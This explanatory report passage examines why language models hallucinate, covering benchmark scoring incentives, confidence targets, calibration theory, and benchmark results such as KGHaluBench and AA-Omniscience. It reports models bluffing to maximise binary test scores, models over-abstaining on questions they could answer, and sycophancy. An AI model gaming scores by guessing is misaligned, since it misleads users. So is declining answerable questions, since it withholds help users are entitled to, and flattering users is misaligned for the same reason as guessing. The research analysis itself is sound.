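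Observation 1 applies to a test-taker that maximises its score. It explains the behaviour of real models only if developers use binary scores to train models or to choose between them. Kalai and colleagues infer from the prominence of binary-scored tests that developers do this. They did not run an experiment to measure how much guessing the tests cause.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025 to find out how common binary grading is. Eight came from HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, two leaderboards that combine existing tests. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from dozens of fields. Nine of the ten used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know".

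The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real user requests on a scale from 1 to 10. Even there, abstaining may be a poor strategy, because the instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem and 5 or 6 to a fair response with issues such as factual errors or hallucinations. Using language models as graders adds another incentive to bluff, since they sometimes mark long, incorrect answers to mathematical problems as correct.

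The ten benchmarks are a small sample, chosen for their influence. The wider HELM collection contains hundreds of tests, and some of them give credit for abstaining. One, a test of social bias, includes questions that give too little information to answer, so "I don't know" is the right response. But Kalai and colleagues are mainly concerned with the scores that developers advertise, and they note that Google and OpenAI both published results on several of the nine binary tests. They therefore doubt that new hallucination tests will help much. A model that did well on such a test by abstaining would still lose points on most other benchmarks.

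### Confidence targets

They propose keeping the existing benchmarks but adding a confidence target t to each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer.

If a model's answer has probability q of being right, its expected score is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive when q > t, zero when q = t and negative when q < t. The model therefore maximises its expected score by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the target. The table gives the expected score for three levels of confidence.

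| Target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The September 2025 preprint gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would raise a model's expected score whenever it was more than two-thirds confident. At t = 0, the scoring is the same as ordinary binary grading.

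Kalai and colleagues note that Indian entrance exams, American mathematics competitions and earlier versions of the SAT have penalized wrong answers, and hallucination researchers have used such penalties too. Their proposal differs because it states a confidence target in each question and applies the method to mainstream benchmarks such as SWE-bench. When the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often does better under a harsh penalty and one that rarely abstains does better under a mild one, so developers have no agreed basis for choosing between them. Stating the target lets a single model adapt its behaviour and do best at every target, so the exact choice of targets matters less.

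The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. In OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, o4-mini is two percentage points ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy but makes almost three times as many errors. With a penalty of one point per error, which corresponds to t = 0.5, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. gpt-5-thinking-mini would lead at any target above about 4 per cent. However, at t = 0.5 it would score higher by abstaining on every question, which earns zero, because fewer than half of its answers were right. Neither model was given a target, so these scores don't show how well the models would have followed one.

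In *Answer or Abstain*, Jiang (2026) worked out how much a learner can gain from abstaining under this scoring rule. Compared with a perfect score, an abstention loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1/(1 − t) points, which is 4 points at t = 0.75 and 10 at t = 0.9. On yes-or-no questions, abstaining does not help when the target t is 0.5 or less, because one of the two answers always has at least an even chance of being right. When t is above 0.5, abstaining can reduce the expected loss by a factor of at most 1/(2(1 − t)), which is 2 at t = 0.75 and 5 at t = 0.9.

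How close a learner can get to this maximum depends on what it has to learn. For arbitrary yes-or-no facts, where no answer gives any information about another, the gain grows in proportion to 1/(1 − t). A guess about a missing fact is then no better than a coin toss and loses an average of 5 points at t = 0.9, whereas abstaining loses 1. Jiang proved that the best possible learner, even when it can abstain, has a worst-case loss on such facts equal to the expected probability of the missing facts. The same quantity sets the minimum hallucination rate for a calibrated model. For some other questions, where the answers follow a pattern, abstention reduces the loss only by a constant factor, however high the target.

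### Behavioural calibration as a test

A behaviourally calibrated model always makes the best choice under a stated target, answering when its chance of being right is above the target and abstaining when it is below. (The preprint mistakenly reverses the condition for abstaining, but Vempala's talk gives it correctly.) Kalai and colleagues prefer this to asking models for numerical confidence, which can produce unnatural statements, such as that a model is 1/365 certain of someone's birthday. Instead of abstaining, a model might look for a less specific answer that meets the target, such as that a birthday is in autumn if it is sure of the season but not the date.

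An auditor can check for behavioural calibration by asking the same questions at several targets and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers. If a model is behaviourally calibrated, at least 90 per cent of the answers it gives at t = 0.9 should be right, and it should answer more questions as the target falls. The auditor doesn't need to add up the model's probabilities over all the ways of wording an answer, a task that complicates most measures of confidence.

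Existing measures of confidence calibration assess the confidence attached to an answer, not the decision to give one. Humanity's Last Exam reports a calibration error alongside accuracy and treats a high value as a sign of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues object that a model could answer every question wrongly, state 0 per cent confidence each time and have no calibration error. Conversely, a model that was always right but always stated 0 per cent confidence would have the largest possible error without ever hallucinating.

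Behavioural calibration may also be easier to achieve than accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out in their article for OpenAI that a small model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to judge how confident to be in its answer. In support, *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* reports that a 4-billion-parameter model achieved confidence calibration comparable to that of frontier models. Following a confidence target that changes between questions is a separate skill, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* notes that an earlier training method failed to produce distinct behaviour at different targets.

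## The view that miscalibration can be used on purpose

A model can also get below the bound without abstaining more often, by moving probability from unseen facts to facts it saw in training. A model that only repeats its training data is the extreme case. Miranda Muqing Miao and Michael Kearns, in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, argue that developers could do this deliberately and in moderation, by training a model on some examples more often than others. Developers usually remove duplicates from training data because duplicates encourage memorisation, but Miao and Kearns suggest putting some back during post-training.

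An early version of their study, from 2025, tested the idea on very simple models. The version published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2026 added experiments with fine-tuned language models.

### Film facts and bigram models

In the early version, Miao and Kearns took 20,000 facts about films from the database IMDb. Each fact lists an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. Any other combination of these items counts as a hallucination. Because they set the frequency of every fact, Miao and Kearns could calculate generative miscalibration directly, which is rarely possible for a large model.

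They gave each fact a number of copies drawn from a Pareto distribution, so a few facts got many copies and most got few. They then drew 5,000 statements at random, with replacement, as the training set. When the copies are spread very unevenly, the sample consists mostly of the same popular facts and contains few singletons. Varying the Pareto parameter that controls this unevenness moved the singleton rate between about 0 and 80 per cent.

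The models were bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it by counting how often the pair occurs in the training data. Such a model can combine parts of different facts. If one training statement lists Zendaya in a film with Timothée Chalamet and another lists her in a film without him, the model may list Chalamet in the second film too.

As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 80 per cent, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to 45 per cent. These hallucination rates are well below the singleton rate, so the models were probably miscalibrated before anyone intervened. If Kalai and Vempala's bound applies, a hallucination rate of 45 per cent at a singleton rate of 80 per cent implies generative miscalibration of at least about 26 percentage points, after subtracting 9 points to correct for the small sample.

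The link with the singleton rate was much weaker when the number of copies followed a bell curve. In that case, the singleton rate stayed between about 70 and 90 per cent whatever the settings. Miao and Kearns found the same contrast when they gave Google's language model Gemini a prompt containing over 1,000 invented statements and had it generate more. Hallucination rose with the singleton rate under Pareto sampling but showed no relationship with it under the bell curve. The narrow range of singleton rates may explain the difference, or the unevenness of the copies may itself affect hallucination.

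### Repeating part of the training data

To change calibration alone, Miao and Kearns kept the training set fixed and altered the trained model. They chose k training statements, added one for each count these statements had contributed, and rescaled the probabilities to add up to one. They call this selective upweighting, and it has the same effect as training on a second copy of the chosen statements.

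The extra copies contain no new facts, so they do not change the probability of the missing facts. Counting them would lower the singleton rate, but the rate would no longer be a valid estimate of that probability, because the copies are not independent draws from the training distribution. Miao and Kearns therefore use the singleton rate of the original data.

Suppose the training data contain two equally common facts: actor A appeared with co-star Z in film X, and actor B appeared with Z in film Y. After Z, a bigram model picks X or Y with equal probability, whoever the actor is, so half of its statements are false. Adding one extra copy of the first fact makes the model start with A two-thirds of the time and pick X two-thirds of the time, so the share of false statements falls to 2 × 2/3 × 1/3, or 44 per cent.

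| Model | Hallucination rate | Generative miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Original bigram model | 50% | 0 |
| One extra copy of the first fact | 44% | 44% |
| Ten extra copies of the first fact | 15% | 49% |
| One extra copy of both facts | 50% | 0 |
| Produces only the two false statements | 100% | 100% |

The first extra copy adds 44 percentage points of miscalibration but removes only 6 points of hallucination. The next nine copies add 5 points of miscalibration and remove 29 points of hallucination. Copying both facts has no effect, because the model's probabilities depend only on the ratios between counts.

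The film experiments followed a similar pattern. Miscalibration jumped when Miao and Kearns upweighted the first 312 statements, about 6 per cent of the training set. It stayed high as they added more, then returned to its original level as the subset approached the full 5,000. Hallucination fell as miscalibration rose, by up to half in training sets with a high singleton rate. But the benefit cannot keep growing with the size of the subset, because upweighting all 5,000 statements doubles every count and restores the original model, including its hallucination rate.

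### Fine-tuning on biographies

For the published version, Miao and Kearns fine-tuned small language models on biographies. They report that repeating about 5 per cent of the training examples cut hallucination by up to 40 per cent.

Repetition lowered the models' accuracy. They regained their earlier accuracy, but comparison models trained without repetition kept improving. Repetition might also make a model generalise less well or bias it towards the repeated material. In the early version, Miao and Kearns left it to future research to find out how their results carry over to more complex models.

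Repetition may also suppress new statements that are true. Uzunoglu and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, in experiments on predicting chemical formulas. They trained the model on the whole set once, three times or five times, rather than repeating only a subset. Repeating the whole set would not change a bigram model, but a neural network adjusts its parameters on every pass and tends to memorise more.

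After three or five training passes, more singletons no longer led to more discoveries. Extra passes helped when the singleton rate was low, but a single pass gave the most discoveries when the rate was high. After repeated training, calibration error also rose with the singleton rate, though Uzunoglu and colleagues measured expected calibration error, which concerns confidence calibration. In a separate test on unseen materials from the same period as the training data, discoveries and hallucinations both rose as singletons became more common. This would be expected if both come from the probability that a model gives to unseen statements.

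### Why direction matters more than size

Generative miscalibration adds up absolute differences, so it measures how far a model departs from the training distribution but not in which direction. If a model never gives a seen and an unseen statement the same probability, no bin contains both. If such a model has a miscalibration of 10 percentage points and the missing facts have a probability of 20 per cent, its total probability for unseen statements can be anywhere from 10 to 30 per cent. Nearly all unseen statements about arbitrary facts are false, so the model's hallucination rate has almost the same range, and the lower bound gives only the bottom of it.

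Upweighting pushes a model towards the bottom because it moves probability onto seen facts. But some of that probability comes from other seen facts, which worsens calibration without making false statements less likely. In the example with two films, the first extra copy raises the probability of the first fact by about 19 percentage points, of which about 14 come from the other true fact and fewer than 6 from false statements. This helps explain why miscalibration can rise sharply while hallucination hardly falls.

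In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) compared upweighting with a change in the opposite direction, differentially private training. This method limits the influence of any single training example by adding random noise, to stop models from revealing personal data. The noise is added regardless of which statements are true.

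They repeated the bigram test with invented facts about a person, a food and a place. Combining 40 people, 25 foods and 25 places gave 25,000 possible statements, and they designated 2,000 of these as true. They drew 200 training statements using Pareto frequencies, fitted a bigram model, and measured how many of 3,000 generated statements were false. In one condition they duplicated k training facts ten times each. In the other they added noise to the count of every possible pair and set any negative counts to zero.

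Upweighting reduced hallucination modestly, though not steadily as k grew. Noise raised hallucination, and more noise raised it further, which is unsurprising given how the noise was added. There are 1,625 possible person-food and food-place pairs, but the 200 training statements contain at most 400 of them, so most counts start at zero. The noise makes about half of these zero counts positive, and the rest, which would have become negative, are set back to zero. The model therefore gives probability to hundreds of pairs that never occurred in training.

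The uneven effect of upweighting is consistent with Miao and Kearns, since the benefit should shrink once most facts have been duplicated. But the effect is modest, which suggests that a reduction of 40 or 50 per cent depends on the set-up. The test is also too small to check the theorem itself. With 11.5 false statements for each true one, the sparsity correction in Kalai and Vempala's bound exceeds 100 percentage points unless one accepts a failure probability above 26 per cent. The comparison is more useful as evidence of how the two kinds of miscalibration work.

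Ramesh and colleagues found a similar difference in larger models. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and had it write new versions from the titles. A second model split each new version into claims and checked them against the original article. On topics in artificial intelligence, the checker accepted 37.7 per cent of claims after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8 per cent with moderate privacy and 31.6 per cent with stricter privacy. The drop from 37.7 to 33.8 per cent was not statistically significant. The private models also spread their probability over more possible next words.

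Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that greater spread does not in itself imply hallucination. Part of the increase in hallucination may come from facts that noise kept the model from learning, which are in practice missing facts. In a test with invented facts, GPT-2 under the stricter privacy settings learned none of them, even when each appeared 60 times in every pass through the data. The link between spread and hallucination is clearer in the bigram test, because noise there directly gives probability to pairs that the training data do not contain.

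### Free generation and forced answers

The bigram models generated statements without being given a subject. An assistant usually has to respond to the question it is given, which limits what miscalibration can achieve. A model that generates freely can generate statements about Einstein's birthday instead of Zdan's. But if a user asks for Zdan's birthday, a model that has not learned the date and does not abstain has to guess.

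Rearranging the model's probabilities does not raise its expected chance of naming the right date. The probabilities of the 365 dates add up to one, so they average 1/365. Since the training data contain no clue to the right date, the model's expected chance of naming it is 1/365 whether it spreads its probability evenly or puts it all on one date.

The table compares three models when 20 per cent of questions concern unseen birthdays. It assumes that the training text always gives an answer and that each model correctly answers every question whose answer appeared in training. The last column gives δ, the 2025 theorem's measure of generative miscalibration.

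| Response to an unseen birthday | Error rate | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a date at random | 19.9% | 0 |
| Always says 1 January | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Says "I don't know" | 0 | 20% |

The model that always says 1 January gives that date a probability far above the cut-off of 1/364, while the training text almost never gives it as the answer to these questions. This raises δ enough to reduce the theorem's lower bound to zero, but the model makes exactly as many errors as the one that picks at random. The model that abstains has almost the same δ, so a large δ does not show whether a model has stopped guessing or has become more confident in its guesses.

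Kalai and colleagues prove a result for forced answers that does not involve calibration. Their Theorem 3 covers multiple-choice questions with exactly one correct answer and no option to abstain:

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt(G)

- err is the model's error rate.
- C is the smallest number of choices that any question has.
- G is the set of classifiers obtained from a family of models, such as all trigram models, by accepting responses above some probability cut-off.
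- opt(G) is the lowest misclassification rate that any classifier in G achieves on the task of judging whether a response is valid.

The proof uses a cut-off drawn at random between 0 and 1, so the classifier accepts each response with the probability the model gives it. Half of the test cases are correct answers. The classifier rejects these at the model's error rate, err, because all the probability not on the correct answer is on wrong ones. This adds err/2 to the misclassification rate. The other half are wrong answers picked at random. These share a total probability of err among at least C − 1 options, so wrongly accepting them adds at most err/(2(C − 1)). At least one cut-off does no worse than the average, so adding the two parts and rearranging gives the theorem.

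The calculation doesn't use calibration because any probability the model doesn't give to the correct answer goes to errors. If the model could abstain, it could move probability from the correct answer to abstention without making an error, and the first step would fail.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", each to be completed with either "her mind" or "his mind". A trigram model predicts each word from only the previous two, here "out of", so it must give the same probabilities in both cases. Always choosing "her mind" gets one sentence right and the other wrong, and splitting the probability evenly gets each right half the time. The error rate is 50 per cent either way, which matches the theorem's minimum for C = 2 and opt(G) = 1/2.

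Theorem 3 depends on the limits of a family of models, so its bound is weak for missing facts. A large neural network could in principle store any list of birthdays, which makes opt(G) close to zero. Theorem 4, a stronger result in the paper's appendix, replaces opt(G) with the misclassification rate of the particular trained model at some cut-off. The same averaging argument then covers unseen birthdays. Any classifier based on the trained model misclassifies half of these test cases on average, so the expected error rate is at least 2 × 364/365 × 1/2, or 364/365, which is the error rate of a pure guess.

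Upweighting might still help when an answer is in the training data but the model recalls it poorly, because repetition can strengthen a weak memory. For unseen facts, it could even make wrong answers more uniform and more confident, if the model learns to fall back on the answers that appeared most often in training.

Many requests fall between free generation and a forced answer. A request for a biography, for example, fixes the subject but lets the model choose what to include. For a well-known person, a model trained to favour familiar facts could write several accurate paragraphs and leave out the details it never saw. If the model has seen nothing about the person, it can avoid making up facts only by declining the request.

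## The objection that abstention replaces false answers with missing ones

Declining a request avoids an error but leaves the user without an answer. Since a model can avoid all errors by never answering, Imamura argues that the real question is how much it can answer correctly without making errors. Critics of abstention similarly argue that a lower hallucination rate is worth little if the model also stops giving right answers it could have given.

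Generative miscalibration is a poor guide to this loss, because δ can stay at zero when a model withholds answers that it knows.

For arbitrary facts, abstaining loses very few right answers in theory. If 20 per cent of birthday questions concern dates missing from the training data, replacing every guess with an abstention loses one right answer in roughly 1,800 questions. The objection is stronger when a model has partial knowledge, so that its guesses are often right, or when it declines questions whose answers it knows.

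### The error–reject trade-off

Engineers studied this problem long before chatbots, under names such as the reject option and selective classification. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out the best policy for a pattern-recognition system that may reject an input instead of classifying it, which is to reject whenever the probability of the most likely answer falls below a fixed threshold. No other rule makes fewer errors at the same rejection rate. Raising the threshold lowers the error rate but increases the rejection rate, and the curve relating the two is called the error–reject trade-off.

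Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and knows its chance of being right on each. The chance is 95 per cent on 40 questions, 80 per cent on 20, 50 per cent on 20 and 10 per cent on 20. The table shows the expected results as the model declines more questions, starting with those it is least likely to get right.

| Questions answered | Right | Wrong | Share of answers that are wrong | Errors avoided per right answer lost since the row above |
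|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66 | 34 | 34% | – |
| 80 | 64 | 16 | 20% | 9 |
| 60 | 54 | 6 | 10% | 1 |
| 40 | 38 | 2 | 5% | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.05 |

The first 20 abstentions remove 18 errors and only two right answers, but removing the last two errors also removes 38 right answers. Supporters and critics of abstention can therefore both be right about the same model, depending on how often it abstains.

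How often a model should abstain depends on how many right answers a user would give up to avoid one error. A confidence target t sets this number at t/(1 − t). At t = 0.75, for example, an error is as bad as three lost right answers, so the model should answer 60 questions and decline 40.

A model can get this trade-off only if it can tell which of its answers are doubtful. If the model in the example declined 20 questions at random, it would lose about 13 right answers and avoid only seven errors.

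In 2010 Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener examined when a learner can avoid all errors. They assumed that some rule in a known set gives the right answer in every case. Their learner answers only when all the rules that fit its training data agree, and abstains otherwise. It never errs, but depending on the rules and the data it may answer in nearly every case or almost none. If the questions are about people's birthdays, the rules that fit the data agree on every birthday in the data and disagree on all the others. The learner therefore answers exactly the questions whose answers it has seen, much like the question-and-answer database that Kalai and colleagues describe. Real models don't recall facts this reliably, so removing their last few errors means withholding many correct answers too.

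### What abstention has cost in tests

In the SimpleQA figures that Kalai and colleagues published for OpenAI, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave two fewer right answers and about 50 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than o4-mini. That seems to put it on the part of the curve where abstaining avoids many errors for each right answer lost. When it did answer, it was right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for o4-mini.

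But these figures only roughly measure how many right answers are lost to abstention, because they come from two different models. The newer model might have given more right answers than o4-mini if it had been made to answer every question. If it would have been right on one in ten of the 52 questions it declined, it lost about five right answers by abstaining, instead of two.

Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models, most released in 2024 and 2025, in *KGHaluBench*. They picked people, businesses, paintings and other subjects at random from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked each model for an overview of about 200 words that included three particular facts, such as a person's occupation and place of birth. An automatic filter sorted the responses into abstentions, hallucinations and on-topic responses (those close enough to a reference description of the subject).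 A second check looked for the three facts in the on-topic responses. The filter matched human judgements 79 per cent of the time and the fact check 88 per cent, so small differences between models mean little.

The table gives results for six of the models as percentages of all responses. For the last four, the on-topic and hallucinated shares are calculated from the abstention and hallucination rates that Robertson and colleagues published.

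| Model | On topic | Hallucinated | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39 | 30 | 31 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 39 | 59 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 46 | 4 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 7 | 49 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 22 | 22 | 56 |

Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B were each on topic in 38.80 per cent of responses, which Robertson and colleagues take as a sign of equally broad knowledge. Llama hallucinated in 30.00 per cent of responses and Gemma in 58.67 per cent. If the two know the same amount, Llama's abstentions replaced only hallucinations. But the figures don't rule out that Llama knows more than Gemma and declined some subjects it could have described.

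The gap is also smaller when only attempted answers are counted. Llama hallucinated in 43.64 per cent of them and Gemma in 60.21 per cent. In both models' on-topic responses, about half of the requested facts were wrong or missing. Declining unfamiliar subjects evidently did not help Llama get the details of familiar ones right.

GPT-5-mini's results support this objection. Its hallucination rate was 18 percentage points lower than that of GPT-4.1-mini, an earlier small model from the same company, but its share of on-topic responses was 32 points lower. Unless it knows far less than its predecessor, it declined many subjects that it could have described. GPT-oss-20B did even worse, declining more than half of the questions and hallucinating on half of those it attempted. A high abstention rate is therefore not evidence that a model abstains on the questions it would get wrong.

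Robertson and colleagues warn that over-abstaining can severely limit a model's usefulness, yet their scoring gives abstentions generous credit. A response earns one point for each correct fact, up to three, and an abstention earns one point. GPT-5-mini therefore scores slightly higher than GPT-4.1-mini, at 49.58 against 48.13 per cent. A model that declined every question would score about 33 per cent, higher than six of the 25 models.

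### Current models on AA-Omniscience

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. Models take the test without search or other tools. The net score adds a point for a right answer, deducts a point for a wrong one and gives zero for an abstention, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5. In October 2026 the company moved to a new version with 3,000 questions, after removing those that had become too easy. Scores on the two versions are not comparable.

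The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it either answers wrongly or declines to answer. It therefore reflects the model's policy on doubtful questions more than the number of false answers a user will see. A model that never answers has a rate of zero, while one that answers every question has a rate of 100 per cent even if it makes only one mistake.

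As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79 per cent. It therefore gets about 12 per cent of the questions wrong and gives a partial answer or none to the other 9 per cent. That makes its hallucination rate roughly 57 per cent. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4 per cent. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8 per cent.

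A model with a low hallucination rate can still give unreliable answers. If a small model got 10 questions in 100 right and had a hallucination rate of 8 per cent, it would get about seven wrong, so about 40 per cent of its answers would be false. About 13 per cent of Claude Fable 5.2's answers are false.

The rate can also rise when a model improves. If Claude Fable 5.2 correctly answered one more question in every 100 instead of abstaining, it would make no more errors, but its rate would rise from 57 to 60 per cent because the denominator would be smaller.

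A September 2026 comparison on the older set of questions shows how different policies can affect two strong models' results. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports an accuracy of 50 per cent and a hallucination rate of 15 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, compared with 63 per cent and 51 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Argon therefore got about 8 per cent of all the questions wrong, and Astra just under 20 per cent. Their net scores are almost the same, at 42 and 43.

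The tie depends on the penalty. Astra leads by 13 points when errors carry no penalty, but Argon would lead by more than 20 with a penalty of three points, which corresponds to a target of 0.75. Whether Argon's caution is worth losing 13 right answers in every 100 questions depends on how much harm an error does, which the benchmark can't determine.

Argon was also five percentage points less accurate than its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, although it scored 23 points higher on the company's overall index of model ability. A model that is so much stronger in other respects probably doesn't know less, so it likely abstained on some questions it could have answered.

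Artificial Analysis now gives some credit for abstaining in its overall index, with 10 per cent of the weight on AA-Omniscience accuracy and 5 per cent on one minus the hallucination rate. This is a step towards the change to the main scoreboards that Kalai and colleagues asked for. A model that declines every question earns the full 5 points for not hallucinating, and a model that answers every question has to get more than half of them right to do better.

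As models learn more facts, the whole error–reject curve improves, and they need to decline fewer questions at any given threshold. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, it reported that frontier models scored only slightly above zero, so they were right barely more often than they were wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 now gets 79 per cent right on a harder set of questions.

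### A limit from computability

Imamura calls a system sound if it never gives a wrong yes-or-no answer, and says it covers a set of questions if it answers yes or no to every question in the set. For some sets of questions, no computer program can be sound and also cover the set, however much it knows.

A standard example from computability theory concerns programs that receive their own text as input. Some print "yes", some print "no", and the rest print something else or never finish. A hypothetical checker reads the text of any program and says whether the program prints "yes" when run on its own text. The checker always finishes and never errs. It must give a definite answer about every program that prints "yes" or "no", but it may abstain on the rest.

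Now write a program D that runs the checker on whatever text it receives. D prints "no" if the checker answers yes, and prints "yes" if the checker answers no or abstains. Then run D on its own text:

- If the checker answers yes about D, then D prints "no", and the checker is wrong.
- If the checker answers no, then D prints "yes", and the checker is wrong again.
- If the checker abstains, then D prints "yes", so D is one of the programs that the checker had to cover.

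No such checker can exist. A checker that never errs has to abstain on D, although the right answer is yes. A programmer could add this answer as a special case, but the result would be a new checker, which fails on a new version of D.

Imamura's theorem applies the same idea to any two computably inseparable sets, such as the provable and refutable statements of arithmetic. Computably inseparable means that no program can answer yes to every member of one set and no to every member of the other, whatever it does with the remaining questions.

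These examples depend on the requirement that the program always finish. Without it, a program could run the program it was asked about and report "yes" or "no" if either appeared. It would never be wrong and would cover both sets, but on some other inputs it would run forever without abstaining. Imamura shows that even this kind of program fails for some harder pairs. In other areas there is no obstacle. For example, an algorithm can settle every statement of arithmetic that involves only addition, though Imamura notes that this does not guarantee that a deployed language model will do so.

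The statistical bounds weaken as the training data become more complete, and a model can escape them by abstaining on everything it has not seen. The computability limit holds even with unlimited data and regardless of calibration. It implies that an error-free program leaves infinitely many questions in the set unanswered, though people may never ask any of them.

The limit hardly matters for ordinary factual questions, but it is a problem for anyone who promises a system that correctly answers every question about mathematics or software.

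### Whether users will accept "I don't know"

A practical version of the objection is that people won't use an assistant that often abstains. Imamura cites experiments that Nirman, Weizman and Azaria reported in 2024, in which many users preferred confident falsehoods to explicit admissions of ignorance. Imamura also cites research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell people what they want to hear. This research suggests that human raters sometimes favour agreeable or convincingly written answers over truthful ones. Training models on such preferences may teach them to guess. A developer whose assistant often abstained might also lose customers to a rival whose assistant always answered.

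This evidence is about which responses people like, and someone who likes a confident answer may change their mind after acting on it and finding it false. Google's decision to release Argon is weak evidence against the objection. Argon gave a partial answer or none to about 42 per cent of the AA-Omniscience questions in September, so at least one large developer seems to think a cautious model can sell. But those questions are much harder than most questions people ask an assistant, and Argon probably abstains far less in everyday use.

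Supporters of abstention can also reply that a model has more options than a full answer and a bare "I don't know". Robertson and colleagues propose "constructive abstention", in which the response tells users how to find reliable information themselves. This makes an abstention more useful, although the user still has to look up the answer.

One option is a partial answer, such as the decade of a painter's birth instead of the exact date. In terms of the error–reject curve, the model replaces a precise answer that has a 50 per cent chance of being right with a vaguer one that has a 95 per cent chance. Such answers currently get little credit. AA-Omniscience does not count a partial answer as correct, and its hallucination rate treats one the same as an abstention.

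Hedging keeps the precise answer and adds a warning. In the example with 100 questions, a model that hedged on the 20 questions with a 50 per cent chance would still give the user ten right answers that abstention would have lost. It would also give ten wrong ones, so the benefit depends on whether people check the answers that carry a warning. A model that hedged on everything would not help them choose which answers to check. Kalai and colleagues recommend that tests give partial credit for appropriate expressions of uncertainty, and hedging on everything would not qualify.

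Sometimes the question is ambiguous, for instance when two people have the same name, and the model can ask which one the user means. The Model Spec, OpenAI's guidelines for how its models should behave, ranks indicating uncertainty or asking for clarification above giving confident information that may be wrong.

Models often abstain because they haven't memorised a fact, such as a birthday, that they could look up with a search engine. The AA-Omniscience figures therefore probably overstate how often an assistant with search would have to abstain. Search cannot remove the need altogether, however. Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy will never reach 100 per cent, whatever a model's size and search abilities, because some questions have no available answer.

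The threshold for the remaining abstentions can vary by user. A person settling a bet might count an error as a quarter as bad as a lost right answer, while a nurse checking a dose might count it as nine times as bad. These weights give confidence targets of 0.2 and 0.9. In the example, the model should answer 80 questions for the person with the bet, with 64 right and 16 wrong, and only 40 for the nurse, with 38 right and two wrong. With a fixed target of 0.9, the person with the bet would lose 26 right answers, and with a fixed target of 0.2, the nurse would get 14 more errors.

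Few people state a confidence target when they ask a question, so an assistant would usually have to infer the stakes from the request. It could get this wrong, since a question about a drug dose may come from a nurse or from someone doing a crossword. A developer who can't tell the two apart will have to serve one of them badly.

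## Which kind of calibration has to be given up

Kalai and Vempala say that post-training reduces hallucination at the expense of calibration. Supporters of abstention want models to be accurate about their own uncertainty, which sounds like better calibration. Both can be right, because Kalai and Vempala are referring to generative calibration and supporters of abstention are referring to confidence calibration.

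### Five models trained on the same text

The example below applies the 2025 definitions of Kalai and colleagues to an invented case. The calculation is new to this report, and it leaves out the sampling terms in their theorem and the rare correct guesses.

In this example, every question asks for a person's birthday. The training text gives the right date 80 per cent of the time and "I don't know" the other 20 per cent, whoever the person is. A quarter of the questions are about people whose date never appears in the training data. The missing facts therefore have a total probability of 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, and the singleton rate is also about 0.20.

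Five models respond to these questions:

- The imitator copies the text's mix of dates and abstentions. If it has not seen a person's date, it picks one at random 80 per cent of the time and abstains otherwise.
- The cautious imitator copies the mix for people whose date it has seen and abstains on everyone else.
- The recaller gives every date it has seen and abstains on everyone else.
- The firm guesser gives every date it has seen and says 1 January for everyone else.
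- The abstainer always says "I don't know".

As before, δ = |a − b|, where a is the model's total probability for the responses that each have a probability above 1/364 under the model, and b is the training text's total probability for those same responses.

| Model | Error | Correct | Abstention | a | b | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Cautious imitator | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
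| Recaller | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Firm guesser | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Abstainer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

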